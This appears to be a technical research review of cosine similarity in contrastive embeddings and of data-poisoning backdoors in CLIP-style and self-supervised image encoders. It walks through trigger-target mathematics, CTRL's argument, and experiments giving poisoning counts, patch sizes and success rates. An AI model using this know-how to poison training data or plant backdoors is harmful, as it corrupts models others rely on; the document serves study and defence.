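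Developers use the same kind of score to clean training data from the web. They run an existing encoder on each image and its caption and discard pairs whose cosine falls below a threshold. This removes many captions that have nothing to do with their images, such as file names and advertising text. The threshold has to suit the encoder. If one encoder typically gives correct pairs a cosine of 0.3 and another gives them 0.15, a threshold of 0.25 keeps most of the data with the first encoder and discards most of it with the second. The news results suggest that filtering also removes some accurate captions, because a caption about an event can fit its photograph and still score low. Passing the filter shows only that the encoder gives the image and text similar embeddings, whatever the reason.

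### The modality gap

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the sphere, although it is trained to match them. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this separation the modality gap. They embedded 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions and found that the average image embedding was 0.82 away from the average text embedding.

They also found that each encoder uses only a narrow part of the sphere. Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, but in CLIP the average cosine was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two texts.

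These figures give a rough value for the average cosine between an image and a text. Let m_I and m_T be the average image and text embeddings. The squared length of m_I is almost exactly the average cosine between two images, the same holds for m_T and texts, and m_I · m_T is the average cosine over all combinations of image and text. Then

‖m_I − m_T‖² = ‖m_I‖² + ‖m_T‖² − 2 m_I · m_T

0.67 ≈ 0.47 + 0.51 − 2 m_I · m_T

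This gives m_I · m_T ≈ 0.15, if Liang and colleagues took both sets of measurements from the same vectors. So two unrelated photographs typically have a cosine of nearly 0.5, while Hessel and colleagues rarely saw a photograph and a caption score above 0.4, even when the caption was correct. A cosine of 0.4 therefore indicates an excellent match between an image and a text but a below-average match between two images.

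Cosine scores from different encoders aren't comparable. The average cosine between two photographs was 0.56 in a network trained to classify ImageNet and 0.99 in a similar network with random weights. The untrained network's scores were higher because it barely distinguished one picture from another. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) recommends cosine over other simple measures for text encoders only when the embeddings are well spread.

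Zero-shot classification works despite the gap. For an image u and a text v_j, split the score into two parts:

u · v_j = u · m_T + u · (v_j − m_T)

The term u · m_T is the same for every text, so it can't affect which text scores highest, but it does affect whether a score passes a fixed threshold. In a search over a mixed collection of images and captions, it also tends to make an image query return unrelated images ahead of matching captions.

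### Why the gap arises

Liang and colleagues trace the gap partly to the encoders' random starting weights, which put each encoder's outputs in a different narrow cone. To test this, they trained two small CLIP models from scratch. The first began with a gap of 1.19 and ended with one of 1.30. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings to remove nearly all of the initial gap, and training still produced a gap of 0.75. The starting weights therefore affect the final gap, but the loss creates one even when training starts with almost none.

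Temperature partly explains the gap between image and text embeddings. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, moving the two sets of embeddings closer together raised the loss, but at higher temperatures it lowered the loss. Fine-tuning at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced the gap.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, propose a different main cause of the gap. A photograph contains far more information than its caption, so the image encoder can't predict which details the caption will mention. But Mager and colleagues found a gap without that imbalance when they trained two image encoders on pairs of altered copies of handwritten digits. The encoders started with identical weights, and neither received richer inputs. At a temperature of 0.01, their outputs overlapped at first and separated as soon as training began. Fahim and Murphy (2024), in *It's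 Not a Modality Gap*, had also found a gap between two encoders for the same kind of data. Missing information in captions may still widen the gap in CLIP, but these experiments show that the loss can produce one by itself.

The size of the gap is a poor guide to an encoder's quality. Across 98 image-text models, Schrodi and colleagues found that a larger gap went with slightly better performance, apparently because factors such as model size affected both. After they controlled for those factors, smaller gaps went with better performance. In a finished model, two of the embedding's dimensions were enough to tell images from texts perfectly, but removing the dimensions that contributed most to the gap made the model worse. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other attempts to close the gap in finished models that had the same outcome. The effect of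 changing the gap also varies by task. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening the gap, and its accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing it.

### Comparing two images in CLIP

CLIP's loss compares images with texts but never with other images. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross the Gap* that this makes image-to-image similarities unreliable. Two images with the same cosine to a caption can be close together or far apart. To test this, they took each query image, found a text-encoder input with a similar embedding, and searched with that embedding instead. Across more than fifteen datasets, this kind of conversion improved searches for similar images and for similar texts.

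Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that an image's cosines with enough captions determine its embedding, although its cosine with a single caption does not. An embedding with d numbers has d unknowns, and each known cosine with a text gives one linear equation. If d texts have linearly independent embeddings, their equations determine the image's embedding, and therefore its cosine with every other image. Herzog and Wang require only that the text embeddings differ, which isn't enough. With the stronger condition, the algebra proves that CLIP's image-to-image cosines follow from its image-to-text cosines, but the image-to-image cosines could still be poor measures of what people mean by similar.

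Herzog and Wang tested retrieval on a simple set of cat and dog photographs, where CLIP scored 99.3% with text queries and 87.1% with image queries. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, scored 81.8% and 84.3% with image queries, so the lack of an image-to-image loss can't explain why CLIP did worse with images than with text on this test. Herzog and Wang think the task is ambiguous, because pictures of a cat and a dog on similar sofas are similar, and an image query can't show that only the animal matters. This also fits Mistretta and colleagues' results, because converting an image to something like a single word would discard the sofa. However, Mistretta and colleagues also found that adding an image-to-image loss during training reduced the problem, so the lack of one may still contribute on harder datasets.

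### When rescaling changes the cosine

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection. They studied matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use. This method gives each user and each item, such as a film, a vector, and predicts the user's interest in the item from the inner product of the two. People then often judge how similar two items are by the cosine between their vectors, although training never used that cosine.

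In one version of the method, X is the table of what each user consumed, and training chooses matrices A and B to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. The λ term discourages large values. A and B appear only through the product ABᵀ, so training can't distinguish them from AD and BD⁻¹, where D is any diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. The two scalings cancel:

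(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

In this example, two items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has vector (3, 1). The table shows the effect of multiplying the item vectors by a diagonal matrix and the user vector by its inverse.

| Scaling of items | Item vectors | User vector | Predictions | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| diag(2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) | (1.5, 2) | 4 and 2 | 0.88 |
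| diag(0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2) | (6, 0.5) | 4 and 2 | −0.88 |

For the middle row, the inner product of the item vectors is 4 − 0.25 = 3.75 and each has squared length 4.25, so the cosine is 3.75/4.25 = 0.88. The three models make identical recommendations and have the same loss, but the items look unrelated in one, nearly identical in another and nearly opposite in the third. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after training doesn't help, because the cosine already does that.

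Steck and colleagues show that when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, and three reasonable scalings produced very different patterns of similarity. If the λ term penalises user and item vectors separately, rescaling changes the penalty, so the cosines are unique. Whether they are the best measure of similarity remains an open question. The proofs cover only linear models, and although Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks, they do not demonstrate them.

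### Bouhsine's reply

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the mathematics but argues that the problem comes from training on one quantity and measuring another. If the loss rescales vectors to length 1 before comparing them, training optimises the cosine directly. Steck and colleagues would mostly agree, since they also blame the free scaling and suggest training on cosine similarity as a remedy.

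The reply works for CLIP's final embeddings. Multiplying the raw image vectors by D and the raw text vectors by D⁻¹ preserves their inner products but changes their lengths. CLIP's loss divides by those lengths, so the cosines and the loss also change, except in special cases. Rotating all the vectors together changes neither the loss nor any cosine.

Bouhsine's paper makes a slip in illustrating the problem. It applies diag(d, 1/d) to both item vectors and states that their inner product stays the same, but in the example above that product rises from 0 to 3.75. The inner product between a user and an item does stay the same, because they receive opposite scalings.

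One of Bouhsine's proofs also has a gap. Bouhsine claims that if item vectors must have length 1, any scaling other than the identity will push at least one of them off the sphere, but the proof omits the case where stretching one coordinate exactly offsets shrinking another. For example, multiplying the unit vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 by diag(√1.5, √0.5) gives about (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. Applying the inverse scaling to the user vectors keeps the predictions the same. A large, varied set of items would normally rule out this special arrangement, so the error doesn't undermine the practical advice.

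### Features from before the projection

Bouhsine lists SimCLR among the methods for which cosine similarity is safe. That is true of the projection head's output z, but users keep the head's input h, and there the freedom to rescale returns. The head begins by multiplying h by a matrix W, and

Wh = (WD⁻¹)(Dh)

Replacing the encoder's output h with Dh and the head's W with WD⁻¹ leaves z unchanged, and therefore the loss too. But if two images have h vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaling them by D = diag(2, 0.5) raises their cosine from 0 to 0.88, so the contrastive loss does not determine which value the cosine takes.

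In practice the initial weights, the optimiser and any penalty on large weights all influence the scaling that training settles on. Everyone who downloads the finished encoder will get the same cosines. Those cosines can be useful, but only experiments can show whether they are. The DINO embeddings that did well in nearest-neighbour classification, for example, also came from before the head. The algebra shows only that a low loss doesn't guarantee useful cosines.

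A linear probe can compensate for a rescaled encoder by rescaling its own weights in the opposite direction, although a penalty on those weights may make this imperfect. A nearest-neighbour test with cosine similarity has no weights to adjust, so two encoders could do equally well with a linear probe but rank neighbours differently.

The same distinction applies within CLIP. Bouhsine's argument holds for the vectors after the final linear projection, which zero-shot classification uses. The loss only indirectly controls the cosines between features taken before that projection. For the same reason, researchers who use cosine similarity to measure a backdoor need to specify the layer, and a large shift in one layer may be small in another.

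### The cause of a high score

Even when the loss fully determines the cosine, the score summarizes everything the encoder detected in both inputs in one number. In the two-dimensional example at the start of the report, a cat photograph with a trigger had a cosine of 0.96 with "dog". A photograph of a dog could have the same score, so the two photographs would be indistinguishable by score alone.

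Models that haven't been attacked show the same ambiguity. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIPScore could match black-and-white news photographs to captions with older dates, in one case choosing 1933 over 1977. The choice was right, but it was probably based on the lack of colour rather than the event shown. CLIPScore might well choose the wrong date for a modern black-and-white photograph.

Herzog and Wang partly narrow down what a score measures by comparing images only along the directions in which the text embeddings of ImageNet's class names vary most. This removes much of the influence of backgrounds and style. It would not necessarily remove a trigger's influence, because a backdoor that moves images towards a class name moves them along the directions this method keeps.

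A direct test is to change one feature and compute the score again. Hessel and colleagues did this with a dataset that pairs correct captions with copies containing one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the correct caption the higher score 87% of the time. The equivalent test for an image is to add or remove a mark without changing any other pixel. Standard benchmarks do not include such pairs, so an encoder can score well on all of these benchmarks and still respond strongly to a mark that none of their images contain.

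## Mathematical arguments for why a trigger moves an embedding

Any shared feature can lower a contrastive loss. Poisoned examples turn the trigger into a feature that helps with matching, so training ties it to the target. This simple explanation of backdoors holds up fairly well for image-text training, but the published argument for image-only training, where no caption names the target, has a serious gap.

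### Poisoned image-text pairs

Suppose the attacker's target is "dog". Each poisoned pair combines a different photograph containing the trigger with a different caption about dogs, so the pairs share only the trigger in the photograph and the dog in the caption. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a paper on detecting such pairs, uses this kind of set-up.

The effect of these pairs is easy to calculate if matrices replace the neural networks. Let x_i be a list of features of image i and y_i a list of features of its caption, and let their embeddings be Gx_i and Hy_i. A simple linear version of the contrastive loss is

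L = average over i ≠ j of (Gx_i) · (Hy_j) − average over i of (Gx_i) · (Hy_i) + (ρ/2)‖GᵀH‖²

The first two terms push mismatched pairs apart and pull matched pairs together. The third stops the matrices from growing without limit. The data affect this loss only through the cross-covariance of images and captions,

S = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_i (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ)ᵀ

where N is the number of pairs and x̄ and ȳ are averages. Each entry of S measures how much one image feature and one caption feature occur together, beyond what chance would produce.

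*Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) analyses this loss, though not for backdoors. It shows that the best solution is GᵀH = S/ρ when the embeddings have enough dimensions. The learned score between an image x and a caption y is then xᵀSy/ρ, so anything the attacker adds to S directly affects the scores. With fewer dimensions, training keeps only the strongest directions of S.

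Write a poisoned image as r + s_i, where r is the trigger and s_i is everything else in the photograph, measured from the dataset's average. Write its caption as c + w_i, where c is the idea of a dog and w_i is the rest. The M poisoned pairs together add to the sum in S

Σ_i (r + s_i)(c + w_i)ᵀ = M rcᵀ + r(Σ w_i)ᵀ + (Σ s_i)cᵀ + Σ s_i w_iᵀ

Every poisoned pair contributes the same rcᵀ, while the other contributions point in different directions and partly cancel. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01% of a dataset of 3 million pairs, or 300 pairs. Over that many pairs, the link between trigger and dog adds up to 300. Unrelated content that varies by about 1 from pair to pair typically adds up to √300, or about 17, along any one direction.

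The cancellation depends on the poisoned photographs being varied. If they all showed a beach, training would link beaches to dogs too. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) makes the same point about attacks that put the trigger in the text, where the poisoned texts need varied meanings so that the model attributes the link to the trigger.

Ordinary mistakes in web data do not build up in this way because, unlike poisoned pairs, they do not all repeat the same error. Nakada and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the pairs is correct and the rest are random mismatches, the error in the learned features still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. They also trained neural networks to match handwritten digits with pictures of clothing. Accuracy was 68.4% when about half the training pairs were wrong, 62.8% when wrong pairs outnumbered right ones by more than two to one, and 15.9% at nearly four to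 one.

### How strong the link is

The honest pairs matter too. Suppose D honest pairs show a dog and mention one, and let v be the look of a dog. If the remaining content is unrelated to dogs, the part of S that concerns dog captions is approximately

(Dv + Mr)cᵀ / N

The trigger and the look of a dog share one direction on the text side, so a model that keeps the link between dogs and dog captions also keeps the link between the trigger and those captions. If r and v are equally strong features, the trigger increases an image's similarity to a dog caption M/D times as much as a real dog does, and the size of the whole dataset cancels out of this ratio.

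With 3,000 clean dog pairs and 300 poisoned ones, the trigger adds a tenth as much to an image's match with "dog" as an actual dog does. If the dataset also has 3,000 clean cat pairs, a cat photograph with the trigger still matches "cat" ten times as strongly as "dog", so the trigger would not change its label. The trigger's strength counts once in training and again when the model processes the image, so a trigger k times as strong has k² times the effect. It would need to be a little over three times as strong for the two matches to be equal.

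InfoNCE makes the attack easier than this calculation suggests. Nakada and colleagues show that, for linear encoders, each training step on CLIP's loss follows the same gradient as a step on a weighted version of S, in which badly fitting pairs have more weight. Suppose the model fits the honest cat pairs so well that each has a weight of 0.05, while each poisoned pair has a weight near 1. The 3,000 cat pairs then have a total weight of 150, and the 300 poisoned pairs have a total weight of about 300. *CovMatch* (2025), a paper on compressing image-text datasets, derives the unweighted loss as an approximation to InfoNCE at high temperature. CLIP finished training at a temperature of 0.01, far from that limit, so the unweighted calculation probably understates the effect of a few poisoned pairs.

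The linear model also assumes part of what it seems to explain. Since G(x + r) = Gx + Gr, the trigger adds the same vector to every image's embedding, including images that were never in the training data. A deep network could instead memorise the poisoned photographs individually, or respond to the trigger only on some backgrounds. Nakada and colleagues also use inner products instead of cosines. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, and the same added vector turns a long embedding less than a short one. The linear argument gives a good reason to expect a link between trigger and target, but only experiments can show how widely the argument applies and how many poisoned pairs are needed to create the link.

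### Which encoder moves

The loss depends on how similar the two embeddings are, so training can fit a poisoned pair by moving the image embedding towards the caption embedding, the caption embedding towards the image embedding, or both. Carlini and Terzis point out that only the first helps their attacker, who aims to corrupt the image encoder. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) solves a linear contrastive loss with one side held fixed. With fixed images, the best embedding for each text is a weighted combination of image embeddings, and the same holds with the roles swapped. The loss therefore has no built-in bias towards changing one encoder over the other, and either can learn the poisoned association.

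Carlini and Terzis make the first outcome more likely by using varied captions. They explain this with targeted poisoning, where one photograph appears with many captions about, say, basketball. Training can improve the fit of every poisoned pair at once by moving the photograph's embedding, or it can move the embedding of every caption. Carlini and Terzis describe the single move as simpler for the model, but they do not prove that training will move the photograph's embedding.

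This reasoning applies only partly to backdoors, because the photographs now vary as well. The captions also share a word, so the text encoder could move them all together by changing how it represents that word. But the word also appears in honest pairs, which favours the attacker. In the example with 3,000 honest dog pairs and 300 poisoned ones, ten out of eleven pairs keep "dog" near pictures of real dogs. The trigger occurs only in poisoned pairs, which all pull it towards "dog", so moving the trigger does little damage to the fit of honest pairs. This advantage weakens if the target is a rare word or the trigger resembles something common in ordinary photographs.

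Both the image and text encoders seem to contribute to a poisoning attack, at least when someone fine-tunes an existing model. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) reports that poisoning changed image embeddings more than text embeddings, although each image in the datasets had several captions, which may have skewed the comparison. Freezing either encoder during fine-tuning weakened the one attack tested this way. Training only the image encoder gave the better result on one retrieval measure, while training only the text encoder did so on another.

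The answer matters for people who use only one of the model's encoders. If the text encoder has moved "dog" towards trigger images, zero-shot classification will go wrong, but a linear probe, which doesn't use the text encoder, may be unaffected. Carlini and Terzis found backdoored models that failed in zero-shot classification but not with a linear probe, and did not establish why. A shift in the text embeddings would explain this, but so would a probe whose learned boundary happens to lie further from the trigger images than the zero-shot boundary.

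### The CTRL decomposition for image-only training

Image-only training has no captions for the attacker to use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack called CTRL, which adds the trigger to some images that already belong to the target class. During training, the developer then makes two views of each poisoned image and pulls their embeddings together.

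Their explanation assumes that the encoder mixes an image and a trigger in fixed proportions. If x is a target-class image, r is the trigger and x* is the combination, then

f(x*) = (1 − a) f(x) + a f(r)

with a between 0 and 1. Marking the second view with a plus sign and multiplying out gives

f(x*) · f(x*⁺) = (1 − a)² f(x) · f(x⁺) + a² f(r) · f(r⁺) + a(1 − a) [f(x) · f(r⁺) + f(r) · f(x⁺)]

The first term compares the object with itself across the two views, the second compares the trigger with itself in the same way, and the last compares the trigger with the object. Li and colleagues argue that training raises this cross term along with the others and so draws the trigger towards the target class. Any image with the trigger would then be embedded closer to that class.

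The algebra is correct, but it uses inner products while the loss uses cosines, and the difference is large. The table assumes that a = 0.3, that f(x) and f(r) have length 1, and that the object and the trigger each have a similarity of 0.9 across views. Every similarity between trigger and object then rises from 0 to 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Li and colleagues' paper.

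| | Trigger and object unrelated (0) | Trigger and object linked (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Object term, 0.49 × 0.9 | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| Trigger term, 0.09 × 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Cross term, 0.21 × (sum of two similarities) | 0 | 0.210 |
| Inner product | 0.522 | 0.732 |
| Squared length of f(x*) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Cosine | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Linking the trigger to the object raises the inner product by 0.21 but the cosine by less than 0.03. Most of the increase in the inner product comes from the mixed vector getting longer, since the average of two vectors is longer when they point in similar directions. The cosine divides that length out. If the two views matched perfectly, their cosine would be 1 whether or not the trigger was related to the object, so the positive pair would not train the model to link them.

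The same problem affects the theorem that Li and colleagues derive from the decomposition. They assume that the two views of a poisoned image have an inner product of at least 1 − ε, and conclude that

f(x) · f(r) ≥ 1 − ε / (2a(1 − a))

With a = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the trigger and object would need a similarity of at least 0.76. But a weighted average of two different unit vectors is always shorter than 1, so requiring its inner product with the other view to be near 1 already forces f(x) and f(r) to be nearly the same. Most of the conclusion is therefore already in the assumption. The bound fails once the mixed vectors are rescaled to unit length. In the table's first column, the views have a cosine of 0.90 even though the trigger is unrelated to the object. Li and colleagues also assume that the trigger is identical in both views, but this only raises the cosine to 0.92 and still doesn't require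 the trigger and object to be related.

They then use the bound to estimate how similar an image from another class becomes to the target class once it carries the trigger. The average similarity is at least a − ε/(2(1 − a)), an expression that rises and then falls as a grows. They take this to mean that too strong a trigger reduces entanglement, and their measurements also show a rise followed by a fall. But the theorem can't explain the measured fall, because a lower bound can drop while the quantity it bounds keeps rising.

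### Uneven views

A better version of the argument assumes that the two views differ. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2024) mentions in a footnote that, after random cropping, one view may contain the trigger and the other the object. The loss then directly compares the trigger with the object as a positive pair.

Suppose one view is 80% trigger and 20% object, and the other is 10% trigger and 90% object, with the other numbers as in the table. Increasing the similarity between trigger and object from 0 to 0.5 raises the cosine from 0.31 to 0.69, which is more than ten times the gain from evenly mixed views. Views can be uneven even when the trigger covers the whole image, because every crop keeps the trigger but can lose most of the object.

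Uneven views also resolve an ambiguity in this kind of poisoning about whether the encoder has to use the trigger. The trigger appears only on target-class images, so an encoder could fit most poisoned pairs by ignoring it. Adding the trigger to an image of a truck or a dog would then leave the embedding unchanged, so there would be no backdoor. But when one view shows the trigger without the truck, ignoring the trigger doesn't help, because it is the best available clue to what the other view contains. Image-text poisoning doesn't have this ambiguity, because the trigger appears on photographs that don't show the target.

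This revised argument still relies on linear mixing. Li and colleagues state that it holds approximately for some encoders, but they do not test it on their own. The argument also doesn't predict how often views are uneven enough to matter, which depends on the crop sizes, the trigger and where the object is.

### Augmentations that remove or imitate the trigger

Random augmentations can work against the attacker by damaging the trigger, so that the encoder never receives it intact. Li and colleagues therefore argue that an effective trigger has to survive augmentation. Augmentation hinders only some triggers, however. Sun and colleagues added blur to the augmentations used on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. CTRL's attack success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, about what guessing would give, while clean accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.0%. An attack that Sun and colleagues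 had optimised against a simulated training run was unaffected, with 98.6% success before and 99.1% after.

An augmentation can also resemble the trigger. If training constantly changes the colours of images, the encoder learns to ignore tint, and a tint then makes a poor trigger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, turn this into a theorem. They call an encoder perfectly trained if any two augmented versions of an image have a similarity of 1. If the trigger T is itself one of the augmentations, then for every image x and every augmentation A

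f(T(x)) = f(A(x))

A trigger image gets the same embedding as any other altered copy of the photograph, so it cannot move to the target.

The proof is valid but nearly restates the definition, because an encoder that completely ignores a change can't respond to it. No real encoder is perfectly trained. The theorem also doesn't rule out attacks that edit the weights, because the edited encoder no longer has to meet the definition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real encoders also ignore changes that merely resemble the augmentations, but this claim needs evidence.

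Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on encoders that the attacker modifies after training, using the BadEncoder method of Jia, Liu and Gong. Across six combinations of datasets, two photo filters had average success rates of 25.9% and 21.5%, while a visible patch planted with a related method reached 96.9%. The averages fit the theory, but one filter's results ranged from 1.2% to 73.0%, and resemblance to the augmentations can't by itself explain that range. They also ran their own attack without the part of its objective that keeps the trigger distinct from the augmentations. Success fell from 99.6% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10, from 98.0% to 52.3% on traffic signs and from 99.8% to 62.6% on house numbers. This is better evidence because it changes only one component, although the weakened attack still worked more than half the time.

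The trigger has to remain visible after augmentation and be a kind of change that the encoder has not learned to ignore, and these two requirements are compatible. Blur may defeat CTRL by breaking either requirement, since it can wipe out a fine pattern during training and can make the encoder less sensitive to fine patterns in general. The experiment by Sun and colleagues doesn't separate these two effects.

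### Negative pairs push poisoned images apart

In SimCLR, two poisoned images in the same batch form a negative pair, so the loss pushes their embeddings apart even though they share the trigger. Sun and colleagues identify this effect with Wang and Isola's uniformity and argue that it works against the backdoor. Alignment ties the trigger to the target class, but uniformity penalises the encoder for grouping trigger images together.

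The numbers from the table show the conflict. If the embeddings of two different target-class photographs have a cosine of 0.3, adding the trigger to both raises it to 0.39 when the trigger is unrelated to the object, and to 0.55 when trigger and object have a similarity of 0.5. With evenly mixed views, the similarity between trigger and object raises the cosine of a positive pair by less than 0.03 and that of a negative pair by 0.16. Whether it lowers the loss overall depends on the temperature, how uneven the views are and how many similar images the batch contains.

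Sun and colleagues tracked the alignment and uniformity of poisoned images while SimCLR trained on CIFAR-10. With their own, more successful attack, alignment was better and the poisoned images were clearly less spread out than with CTRL or an earlier patch attack. They conclude that a successful attack has to resist uniformity. The measurements are consistent with that, but the three attacks differ in many ways, and a successful backdoor partly consists of poisoned images clustering together. Showing that uniformity is the cause would require changing the strength of the uniformity pressure while keeping the trigger the same.

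Comparing training methods comes closer to such a test. BYOL and SimSiam have no negative pairs, so if negatives were the main obstacle to the attack, the same trigger should succeed more often with these methods. In the results of Sun and colleagues, CTRL succeeded more often with BYOL than with SimCLR on one dataset and less often on two others. They regard SimSiam's stop-gradient as another way of keeping images apart, which would explain why removing negatives doesn't reliably help the attacker. This interpretation also makes the theory harder to test, because any method that avoids collapse must keep images apart.

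The pressure should be much weaker in image-text poisoning, where attackers need fewer examples. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images and trained in batches of 512, so a typical batch held about five poisoned images. At the 0.01% rate that Carlini and Terzis tested, with batches of 1,024, only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned pair, and very few contained more than one.

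## Experiments that poison the training data

Researchers test how many poisoned examples it takes to backdoor a real network by training encoders on data with a known number of them. In image-text training, 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million produced a backdoor that worked about half the time. The main image-only experiments used poisoning rates 50 to 100 times higher, although much of that difference comes from dataset size.

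### A few poisoned pairs among millions

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web, and on 15 million pairs from YFCC, another web collection. They used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the image encoder and trained each model for 30 passes through the data. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

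The targeted attack used no trigger. It added copies of one randomly chosen photograph to the training data, with captions that mentioned a randomly chosen ImageNet class. With three such pairs among 3 million, the model assigned the photograph to that class 40% of the time. This figure comes from 32 models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, which is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

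On YFCC, 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. This was half the success rate on the smaller dataset, even though the poisoning rate was the same and there were five times as many poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison. With so few models, the difference could be chance, so it's unclear from these results how the attack scales.

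For the backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a checkerboard patch covering about 0.5% of the picture on many photographs and gave each one a caption about the target class. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the training data, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a review of the field by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), lists the success rate as above 90%, a figure that Carlini and Terzis don't report for their backdoor.

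### The effects of count, data, model and patch size

Training 32 models for every setting would have taken too much compute, so Carlini and Terzis switched to a steadier measure, the backdoor z-score. It compares the similarity among trigger images with the similarity among ordinary images. A score near 0 means that the trigger has no effect. A high score means that trigger images cluster, though not necessarily at the target. Each result comes from eight models.

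With 75 poisoned pairs, the score was 2.5 when the patch always appeared in the same corner and nearly 0 when its position varied. Above about 300 pairs, varying the position gave a much stronger effect than keeping it fixed, and the trigger worked wherever it appeared in a test image. The encoder seems to need more examples to recognise a patch anywhere than in one place.

The effect of 300 poisoned pairs stayed about the same as the dataset grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the attack stayed effective up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. This suggests that the attacker needs a certain number of examples rather than a certain share. The unweighted linear calculation instead predicts that the trigger weakens steadily as the dataset gains honest pairs about the target. The extra weight that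 InfoNCE gives to badly fitting pairs might explain why the effect stayed steady, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger. With 5 million, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. The larger models were also more accurate, so the capacity that helps a model learn real objects probably also helps it learn the patch.

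Patch size mattered only for small patches. At a rate of 0.0025%, a 2 × 2 pixel patch had no effect on 224 × 224 images. The attack began to work at 4 × 4 and was stronger at 16 × 16. Larger patches gave no clear further gain, and the effect may have declined at 32 × 32.

### When zero-shot classification fails but the probe does not

In the targeted attacks, zero-shot classification and a linear probe trained on 50,000 ImageNet pictures failed together. With backdoors, only zero-shot classification failed in some cases, and Carlini and Terzis did not explain why.

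The modality gap is another possible explanation, besides a shift in the text encoder or an unusual probe boundary. A probe learns each class from photographs, and CLIP places photographs of dogs some distance from captions about dogs. Poisoning might therefore move a trigger image close enough to the captions for CLIP to match it with "dog", without moving it close to photographs of dogs.

Carlini and Terzis found that pairs of trigger images had an average similarity of 0.78 in one backdoored model, so its image encoder had certainly changed. This result doesn't establish where the trigger images clustered. Comparing them with both captions and photographs of the target class, before and after poisoning, would help distinguish between the explanations.

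### Marking the target's own pictures

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) poisoned the data for image-only training. They put a patch on half the training pictures of one class in ImageNet-100, about 650 pictures or 0.5% of the dataset. They then trained encoders with BYOL, MoCo v2 (a contrastive method like SimCLR) and MSF (which extends BYOL by also pulling each picture towards its nearest neighbours). They added a linear classifier, trained on 1% of the labelled pictures, to each encoder.

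Saha and colleagues counted false positives, the test pictures from other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. ImageNet-100 has 4,950 test pictures outside the target class, so dividing a count by 4,950 gives the attack success rate. The table shows averages over ten combinations of target class and patch.

| Method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Success rate | Range of counts, poisoned encoder |
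|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9% | 96 to 1,480 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% | 289 to 3,682 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% | 14 to 2,520 |

The patch was on every test picture, including those given to the clean encoders, so the increase comes from the poisoning. Success also varied widely. With BYOL, one combination of target class and patch succeeded on about 74% of the pictures and another on about 6%. Since the target class and the patch changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

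Doubling the poisoning rate to 1% raised the MoCo v2 count to 1,683, while at 0.05% the count was almost the same as for a clean encoder. Saha and colleagues also poisoned the full ImageNet at 0.1%, using every training picture of Rottweilers. The classifier assigned 1,013 trigger images to that class, about 2% of the total, compared with 52 for a clean encoder. But the five most common wrong answers were all breeds of dog. The trigger had moved the images' embeddings towards dogs in general, so the success rate for one breed understates the shift.

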